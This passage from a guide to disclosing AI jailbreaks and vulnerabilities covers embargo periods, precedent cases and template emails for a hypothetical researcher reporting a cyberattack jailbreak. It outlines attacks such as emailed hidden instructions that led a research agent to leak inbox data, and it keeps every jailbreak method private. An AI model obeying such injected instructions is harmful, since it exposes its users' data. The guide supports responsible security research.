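- more time if the repair is exceptionally complex
- notice to everyone affected before publication if the same problem runs through many projects

If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. These periods apply to flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep a 90-day deadline. A critical flaw Anthropic reported on 7 December 2026, the day Halloran wrote to Northmoor, could stay private until 7 March. One it reported on 1 January would reach its deadline on 31 January, five weeks sooner.

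Anthropic said its old policy assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that "neither assumption holds today". Its own figures cast some doubt on the claim that fixes no longer happen at human speed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, but some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Models seem to have sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

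In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI says it leaves disclosure timelines open-ended because its models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix properly. It usually publishes only with the recipient's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the recipient doesn't respond, hasn't acted with appropriate diligence or seems unlikely to act. It may also do so if there is credible evidence of attacks, or to protect the public interest.

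A reporter can't hold either company to its policy, because Anthropic says its policy doesn't generally cover reports from outsiders and OpenAI says nobody may rely on its policy. Both policies were also written for software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. Still, they are good evidence of what each company considers reasonable when it reports a vulnerability to someone else. Anthropic would struggle to call 90 days aggressive when it gives volunteers 30, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that publishing without consent is always wrong.

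Both companies set stricter terms for the security reports they receive. A reporter negotiating a disclosure date can politely point out the difference, but is still bound by any terms they have already accepted.

### Precedents from AI research

Researchers have applied the 90-day custom to AI products since at least 2023. On 11 July that year, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages it had memorised from its training data, some of which contained personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the method in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied.

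The researchers thought their particular method was easy to block, but that blocking it would not fix the underlying flaw, which was that the model had memorised the data. The news site 404 Media reported that about a week after publication, ChatGPT was answering such requests with a warning that they might break OpenAI's terms. This addressed the method but left the memorised data in the model. A weakness in this precedent is that 50 days passed between the discovery and the report. An embargo starts when the company hears about the flaw, but users are already exposed before then.

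In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had used ordinary API requests to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, which turns the model's internal calculations into scores for possible next words. They told every company they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case a variation of the attack worked on their models. The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers, checked the results with its help, and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

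The researchers describe this sequence in their disclosure statement but don't give the number of days, so the case doesn't support any particular length of embargo. It is more useful as an example of agreeing on what to publish. The researchers published their method and the size of the two older models' internal layers. At OpenAI's request, they left out that size for a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took very little away from the paper.

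The security company Radware reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, and the agent might follow them and leak information from that person's inbox. Radware's tests showed that the attack had stopped working by early August, about seven weeks later, but OpenAI hadn't told Radware about any fix. OpenAI marked the flaw as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the report, and Radware published a detailed account on 18 September, 92 days after the report.

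Ninety days was enough in Radware's case, and OpenAI probably needed only about half that time. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so users didn't have to install a fix. Without its own retests, Radware wouldn't have known about the fix for another month.

These cases concern leaked data and a copied part of a model. None involves a jailbreak that helps people build weapons or attack computers, so they are weaker precedents for publishing how such a jailbreak works.

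### Reasons for a shorter embargo

A company that hosts its own model can protect all its users at once, without waiting for them to install an update or giving attackers a patch to study. The 30 days that Project Zero used to add after a fix would therefore achieve little for a hosted chatbot, unless other companies' products still run the older version.

A new classifier can also be much quicker to produce than a new model, as in Anthropic's hurried repair of Fable 5.

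A jailbreak may not stay secret for 90 days. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had compared an automated attack system with human entrants in its biology bounties. On 24 combinations of test question and classifier, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and an outsider may not have access to an equally good system. Even so, someone else's software could find in a weekend a jailbreak that took one person a month. A company with such a system can also use it to test a fix quickly, so it has less reason to ask for a long delay.

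### Reasons for a longer one

Some flaws can't be fixed quickly. If a classifier can't block the harmful requests without also blocking thousands of harmless ones, the developer may have to retrain the model and then check that the new version isn't worse at something else. An agent that leaks data may need a different design, so that text from a stranger can no longer trigger an outgoing message.

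Google's Project Zero has given companies more time for problems like these, but rarely. By July 2025, it had extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extended case it lists, at 216 days, involved Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. A company that asks Halloran for seven months should be able to explain why its problem is that unusual.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may also need more time, because the reporter has to notify each company separately and the last one to hear about it should have more than a week to respond. But giving the slowest company an unlimited extension would leave the other companies' users exposed, so it is better to set one date for all of them.

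Weapon instructions stay dangerous even after the company fixes the model that produced them. That is a good reason never to publish the instructions, but it doesn't justify concealing for years that the model once provided them.

### Where the software rule breaks down

Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that attackers still have a lot of work to do. Its reports usually cover only one of the flaws an attack needs, and an attacker who could put together the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument fails for most jailbreaks. If Halloran published her method while it still worked, a beginner could use it to get a ransomware program the same afternoon.

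When the deadline for a jailbreak passes, the researcher should therefore publish an account of what happened, including the product, the type of harm, the dates and the company's response. The method should stay private for as long as it works anywhere. Northmoor would then face less pressure than a software company, because a general statement is easier to ignore than a working attack. It would still have to explain to its customers why it had left a known flaw open for three months.

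Waiting until the company has fixed the jailbreak doesn't work either, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier that blocks nearly every attempt, like the one for Fable 5, counts as a fix. Project Zero had the same difficulty with ordinary software. It will still record whether a company has fixed a flaw, but it no longer lets that change the publication date. The same approach suits jailbreaks even better. On the agreed day, Halloran can publish the success rate from her latest retest and let readers decide whether the jailbreak has been fixed.

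Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer can repair the next version, and companies that host the current one can add classifiers, but nobody can change the copies already downloaded. Once the hosts have had time to act, further waiting protects almost no one. Publishing the method could still help an attacker, though perhaps not much if the attacker can simply remove the model's safeguards.

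### Which period to ask for

Ninety days is still a sound default for most reports about hosted models. It is familiar to security teams, long enough for a classifier and for some retraining, and more generous than the rules that Google and Anthropic are adopting for themselves. The main exceptions depend on who is already using the flaw and what the company can do about it:

| Type of flaw | Period to propose | What to publish at the end |
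|---|---|---|
| Security bug in a hosted AI product | 90 days; 60 or even 30 will become easier to defend as Project Zero changes its rule | Full details if the company has fixed it |
| Jailbreak of one company's hosted model | 90 days, with a request for a temporary block in the first two weeks | An account without the method, unless retests show that it no longer works anywhere |
| Any flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days, with a short extension if the company is working on it | A warning that helps people protect themselves |
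| Flaw that needs retraining or a new design | 90 days, then an extension to a named date if the company can show progress | An account without the method |
| Jailbreak that affects several companies | 90 days from the day the last company is told | An account that names the companies and their responses, without the method |
| Jailbreak that gives serious help with biological or chemical weapons | 90 days for a general statement, after consulting a government body | The existence of the flaw and the company's response, never the method or answers |
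| Flaw in an open-weight model | 45 days, so that hosts can add protections | The risk and the affected versions, without the method |

The 7-day period comes from Google's and Anthropic's rules for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the 45-day period comes from CERT/CC. Nobody has tested any of these periods on jailbreaks, so a reporter should treat them as opening proposals and consider another date if the company gives a specific reason for it.

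Halloran's flaw fits the second row. She could have justified 45 days, because Northmoor hosts Model X and she needed only about 12 hours to find the jailbreak. The longer period is reasonable for a first report to a company she doesn't know, provided Northmoor doesn't spend it waiting. If Northmoor hasn't mentioned a temporary block by 21 December, she should ask for one, since an attacker could find the same method long before March.

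## Writing the embargo terms and acting on them

Ruth Halloran's first email covers the embargo in three sentences, which propose 90 days, give the publication date and invite Northmoor to suggest another. That is enough to start triage, but it doesn't settle who she may tell before March, what would make her publish sooner or whether Northmoor can read her draft. She can cover these points in a one-page list of terms and send it when someone at Northmoor replies, or with her first reminder if nobody does.

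### Why the terms should read as a request

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an embargo as a courtesy the reporter offers the company, unless the two have a binding agreement. Northmoor can't demand Halloran's silence, and she can't make it accept 8 March.

A company's own rules can change this for a reporter who has accepted them. Anthropic asks people who find security bugs not to tell the public or any third party that a bug exists until they receive written notice. In the same clause, it says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These statements conflict if the notice never comes. A reporter could argue that the right is worthless if Anthropic can block it by staying silent. But Anthropic would judge that argument, so anyone who publishes without the notice should assume the safe harbour no longer protects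 them.

Anthropic also tells bounty participants to follow HackerOne's guidelines. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow publication as a last resort if a company hasn't answered a formal request for 180 days, even though the reporter has sent reminders at least every 30 days. This exception doesn't apply if the company's policy forbids publication, so it probably doesn't help someone still waiting for Anthropic's written confirmation.

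These rules cover security bugs. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that people may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. OpenAI asks people who report security bugs to keep the details private while it works on a fix, then offers to coordinate a timeline, but it doesn't limit how long the fix may take. Anyone sending a report should save a dated copy of the policy that day, because Anthropic applies the version in force when it receives the report.

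Mentioning a publication date isn't a threat in itself, since Anthropic asks reporters to include any plans to publish. But it denies safe harbour to reports that are conditional or involve threats. This sentence would count as one:

> Fix this by 8 March or I will release the full jailbreak and let the newspapers decide how safe your model is.

Halloran could write this instead:

> I plan to publish a short account, without the method, on 8 March 2027. If publishing then would put anyone at risk, please tell me why and suggest another date.

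In the first version, Halloran threatens to help attackers if Northmoor's engineers are late. The second describes a publication that is safe whether or not the engineers have finished, and gives them a way to change the date. A politely worded sentence can still be a threat, such as "I would hate for this to reach the press before you reply."

Even a question about rewards can sound like a threat in a first message. CERT/CC has seen inexperienced companies react badly to reporters who only asked whether there was a bug bounty.

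### The clauses, one at a time

The 90-day embargo should start when the reporter sends the report. If it started when the company confirmed the flaw, the company could delay publication indefinitely by never confirming it.

> The embargo starts on 7 December 2026, the day I sent you the report. If you could not open attachment A because of a mistake on my side, I will count from the day you receive a working copy.

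**End date.** CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* suggest stating commitments as a minimum or maximum time, such as "not more than 90 days". A calendar date is clearer because nobody has to count days. Google moves any deadline that falls on a weekend or US public holiday to the next working day, and Halloran does the same.

> The embargo ends at 17:00 UTC on Monday 8 March 2027.

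That is 9 a.m. in California and late afternoon in the UK, so staff in either place would be at work when she publishes.

**What stays secret.** Some details should remain private after the embargo ends, so the clause has to cover both periods.

> Until then, I will not publish anything about the flaw, including the fact that it exists. Afterwards, I will withhold the exact prompts and the harmful answers, and keep the method private while it works on any product I know of. Please tell me before you share the method outside Northmoor.

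The last sentence is worth including because a company may share the report with others. OpenAI, for example, treats security reports as confidential but may pass them to "relevant partners". A reporter who wants to announce early that the flaw exists, as Project Zero does, should say so in that sentence.

**Who else may know.** The reporter may need to tell other people before the embargo ends.

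> During the embargo, I would like to be able to tell CERT/CC, other developers whose models have the same flaw, and a government body responsible for AI security. I would tell you first unless the danger is immediate, and I would ask each of them to keep to the same embargo date.

Anthropic lets people report similar flaws to other companies, but its ban on telling third parties has no exception for coordinators or governments, so a reporter should ask for one. OpenAI allows itself to inform such bodies, including CISA, without the software maker's consent when it reports flaws in other organisations' software.

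Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC warns that the chance of an embargo failing grows dramatically with the number of parties, and suggests a shorter embargo for large cases. Notifying a dozen companies would probably justify an embargo shorter than the usual 90 days.

If one company insists on publishing before the others are ready, CERT/CC suggests shortening the embargo for everyone, telling that company later, or leaving it to find out on publication day. The last option is nearly always the worst. For a jailbreak, shortening the embargo is usually best, because a company can't protect its users from a flaw it doesn't know about.

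**Progress reports.** Anthropic promises its best efforts to keep reporters updated, and OpenAI promises updates when there is something noteworthy to share. Neither says how often, so Halloran suggests dates:

> Could you send me a short update by 21 December, 21 January and 22 February? It would help to know whether you have reproduced the flaw, whether you have put a temporary block in place and when you expect a lasting fix. I will answer your questions within two working days.

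The reporter should keep answering the company's messages during the embargo. CERT/CC tells companies that they don't have to keep contacting a reporter who stops answering, and may go on to publish without her. A reporter who can't follow the case for three months can still send the report, since many companies welcome one even if they never hear from its author again, but she should say so at the start and ask a coordinator to take over.

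**More time.** The company should have to explain why it needs an extension.

> If you need more time, please write by 22 February to say what you have finished, what remains and what new date you propose. I would normally agree to 14 more days, which would move publication to 22 March.

CERT/CC advises reporters to consider how responsive the company has been. Halloran can easily agree to two more weeks if Northmoor has sent regular updates and already blocked most attempts, but has much less reason to agree if Northmoor's first message arrives on 5 March.

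**Earlier publication.** Once attackers are using a flaw or its details become public, CERT/CC considers the embargo effectively over and tells both sides to publish whatever advice they have. For a jailbreak, that advice should warn the people at risk and leave out the method.

> If either of us learns that someone is using the method or has published it, we would tell each other the same day and agree on a public warning within 7 days. If someone else reports the same flaw to you, please let me know so we can reconsider the date. If you fix the flaw early and my retest confirms it, I'd be happy to publish sooner with your agreement.

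Halloran has to ask whether anyone else has reported the flaw, because only Northmoor would know. CERT/CC advises companies to reconsider an embargo after a second independent report, because a second report suggests that the flaw is easy to find.

**Reading the draft.** The company should have a chance to correct mistakes, but it shouldn't be able to block publication by withholding approval.

> I will send you my draft on 1 March. I will correct factual errors and remove anything that could help an attacker. You are welcome to add a statement of up to 200 words. I will decide the final text.

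CERT/CC shares its drafts with both the company and the reporter. It also publishes statements from companies that disagree with its assessment.

**Credit.** The reporter should give the exact name they want the company to use.

> If you publish anything about this flaw, please credit "Ruth Halloran, independent researcher".

Anthropic credits reporters, with their permission, only if it decides to publish something. OpenAI credits people by name or alias in its security advisories, but it doesn't generally create an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue for flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks. Halloran's own account may therefore be the only public record of her work.

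### If the reporter has signed an NDA

If Halloran had signed an NDA covering the report, she couldn't publish on 8 March just because 90 days had passed. She would need Northmoor's consent:

> I understand that our agreement of [date] covers this report. May I publish the attached summary on 8 March 2027, and may I send the method to other affected developers now? If not, please tell me which parts you object to and when you would reconsider.

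Attaching the exact text lets Northmoor approve some parts and reject others. If nobody answers, Halloran still has no permission. She should ask again, then consult a lawyer before telling anyone else, including a coordinator. The lawyer can also advise whether she may report the flaw to a government body despite the contract.

The NDA may also cover the correspondence, as it does in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). A participant who was refused permission to publish couldn't publish the refusal either.

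### The calendar for Halloran's report

Northmoor hasn't promised a reply date, but Halloran can use other companies' targets as a guide: Anthropic and OpenAI aim to reply to security reports within three business days.

| Date | Day | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December 2026 | 0 | Halloran sends the report |
| Thursday 10 December | 3 | Northmoor acknowledges it |
| Monday 14 December | 7 | If nobody has replied, she writes again |
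| Monday 21 December | 14 | First update due; if there is still no reply, she contacts a coordinator |
| Thursday 21 January 2027 | 45 | Second update due |
| Monday 22 February | 77 | Third update due; she repeats her tests; last day to ask for more time |
| Monday 1 March | 84 | She sends Northmoor her draft |
| Sunday 7 March | 90 | The 90 days end |
| Monday 8 March | 91 | She publishes |
| Monday 22 March | 105 | She publishes if she has agreed to a 14-day extension |

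### When nobody replies

Halloran's reminder should be short and include anything that can't wait:

> I sent you a report about Model X 2.1 on 7 December and have not had a reply. Could you confirm that it has reached the right team? Please also preserve the logs for the requests in attachment A, which may start to expire on 23 December.

She shouldn't add "if I hear nothing, I will assume you accept my terms", because an unanswered request isn't an agreement. If Northmoor doesn't reply, she can continue with her own plan and describe it as hers, but she can't later write that Northmoor accepted the embargo. Northmoor also can't claim that she accepted a duty of confidentiality that it never proposed.

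On 21 December, she could send CERT/CC this message through its reporting form:

> I would like help contacting Northmoor about a jailbreak that makes its Model X 2.1 assist with cyberattacks. I wrote to safety@northmoor.example on 7 and 14 December and have had no reply. I have proposed publishing on 8 March 2027. Could you work to that date? I can send the method encrypted, but please ask me before sharing it with anyone but Northmoor. You may give Northmoor my name.

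The message gives the publication date because CERT/CC's usual 45-day period starts with its own first attempt to contact the company, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If CERT/CC first wrote to Northmoor on 22 December, the period would end on 5 February, a month before Halloran's date, unless she negotiated a different one.

The request to limit sharing also matters, because CERT/CC may give a report to anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including companies whose products aren't affected, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Wide sharing makes sense for a software bug that many people have to patch, but few people need a working jailbreak. CERT/CC may not accept the restriction, and it decides its own publication date, so Halloran should get an answer before sending the method.

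If Northmoor ignores CERT/CC too, CERT/CC will try to alert companies that build on Northmoor's product, send a reminder and publish a note. CERT/CC may also decline the case because the severity is low or it lacks the time. HackerOne offers a similar service but requires evidence of earlier attempts at contact. If it accepts a report, it tries the company several times over 30 days. Halloran should ask whether HackerOne accepts jailbreaks before sending any details.

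A company may also reply once and then go silent. CERT/CC considers it unresponsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed. If there was no agreed date, the company counts as unresponsive six weeks after its last response. If Northmoor acknowledged the report on 10 December without agreeing to a date and never wrote again, the six weeks would end on 21 January. Halloran could then bring in a coordinator or publish her account without the method. If she publishes, she should send Northmoor a copy a few days earlier to give it a last chance to respond.

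### When the company replies but doesn't act

If the 21 January update contains only a line such as "We take safety seriously and are looking into this", the company has acknowledged the report but hasn't shown any progress. Halloran should then ask whether anyone has run the method, what happened and who is responsible for the fix. If she still gets no clear answer, a coordinator may be able to help.

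Northmoor might reply that jailbreaks are outside its programme. CERT/CC advises companies to deal with an out-of-scope report as usual if they can fix the flaw. If a reporter seems to have broken the testing rules, it advises the company to fix the flaw and consider the reporter's conduct separately, often with no more than a gentle reminder. A triager who starts by threatening the reporter may never receive the details needed for the fix.

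If Northmoor reviews the report and refuses to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's implied obligation to coordinate with the company effectively over. Halloran should first ask for the reason, because Northmoor may have found that the answers add nothing to what existing tools provide. If she still disagrees, she can tell a coordinator and publish her account before March. Publishing the method would still be unsafe, because it will now keep working indefinitely.

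### When the company refuses the date

Suppose Northmoor says that it needs until July. Halloran could answer:

> Thank you for explaining. Which part of the work will take until July, and could you add a temporary block before then? I can move publication to 22 March. If that is still too early for the full account, I could publish only the product name, the type of harm and the dates that day, and the test results later.

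This gives Northmoor more time without letting it keep the flaw's existence secret until July. If it rejects every date, Halloran isn't obliged to wait indefinitely, unless she has accepted rules or a contract that require her to. Similarly, when OpenAI reports a flaw, it says it may disclose it if the two sides differ materially about severity or patching.

### When the fix doesn't hold

Suppose Northmoor adds a classifier on 4 February and announces that it has fixed the flaw. On 22 February, Halloran retests tasks 1 to 4, and 6 of 20 attempts still work. The success rate on those tasks has fallen from 100% to 30% (95% Wilson interval about 15% to 52%), but an attacker would still need only three or four tries on average to succeed.

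She should send Northmoor the results and the new request identifiers that day. A failed fix is a good reason for a 14-day extension if the company has a plan for a better fix, but it shouldn't restart the 90 days, because a company could then keep the flaw private by releasing one weak fix after another. If Halloran finds a different method that gets past the new classifier, she should report it separately, with its own embargo.

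### When the method leaks

If someone posts what looks like her jailbreak on social media, Halloran should send the link the same day to Northmoor and anyone else she has told about the flaw. She shouldn't share the post or publicly confirm that the prompt works, since attackers would then know which of many supposed jailbreaks is worth trying. Northmoor should rate the flaw's severity again. Halloran and Northmoor can then publish a warning, even if Northmoor can say only that it is working on a fix.

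CERT/CC recommends against punishing suspected leakers, although each party can choose whom to work with in the future. A leak is hard to trace, and someone else may have found the method independently. If Halloran's own account or device was the source, she should tell Northmoor immediately, because it needs to know what else the attacker may have taken.

### What to publish at the end

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) is an example of a short public account of a jailbreak. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days later. The note has sections for an overview, a description, the impact, the solution and acknowledgements, followed by the company's name and the dates. CERT/CC says an attacker could have obtained instructions for making weapons or drugs, but doesn't print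 any. It confirms that its staff reproduced the jailbreak, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and thanks the reporter, Dave Kuszmar, by name.

Halloran could improve on CERT/CC's note. CERT/CC gives no success rate and doesn't say what OpenAI changed or whether anyone retested the jailbreak afterwards. It quotes OpenAI under "Solution" but records elsewhere that it received no company statement, which could confuse readers. The description also outlines the technique, and the title hints at it. OpenAI had already mitigated that flaw, and an outline may help other developers check their own models, but Halloran shouldn't include one while her method still works on any product.

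She can divide her material like this:

| Publish | Keep back |
|---|---|
| Product, version, access channel and test dates | Exact prompts, even with the harmful request removed |
| Type of harm | Harmful answers, including extracts |
| Success rate, control and latest retest | Request identifiers and the full test log |
| Severity ratings from both sides, with reasons | Any reason that would reveal the method |
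| Dates of the report, replies and fix | Names of individual staff, unless they agree |

If the method stops working everywhere, she can describe the general idea so other developers can learn from it. The exact prompts should stay private, because a small change might make them work again and someone may be running an older model. Defensive researchers who need them can ask her or Northmoor.

After the partial fix in February, her account could begin:

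> **Jailbreak of Northmoor's Model X 2.1 for cyberattacks**
>
> In November 2026, I found a jailbreak that made Model X 2.1 help with cyberattacks through its public API. It succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts. Without the jailbreak, 1 of 50 attempts succeeded. Nine of the answers went beyond anything I could find elsewhere in two hours of searching. I reported it to Northmoor on 7 December. Northmoor replied on 10 December and added a classifier on 4 February 2027. On 22 February, I retested the jailbreak on the four kinds of task where it had always worked, and it succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. I am not publishing the method because it still works some of the time. Northmoor's statement is below.

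If Northmoor had never answered, she would do better to write "Northmoor had not replied by 8 March" than "Northmoor ignored me", because she doesn't know whether anyone read her messages. She should also avoid giving the jailbreak a catchy name, because CERT/CC has seen clever marketing by the people reporting a flaw bring it more attention than its severity deserved. If a journalist asks for the prompt to check her account, she can instead offer the test results and any correspondence she is free to share, and suggest an independent expert who could watch her run a harmless stand-in task.
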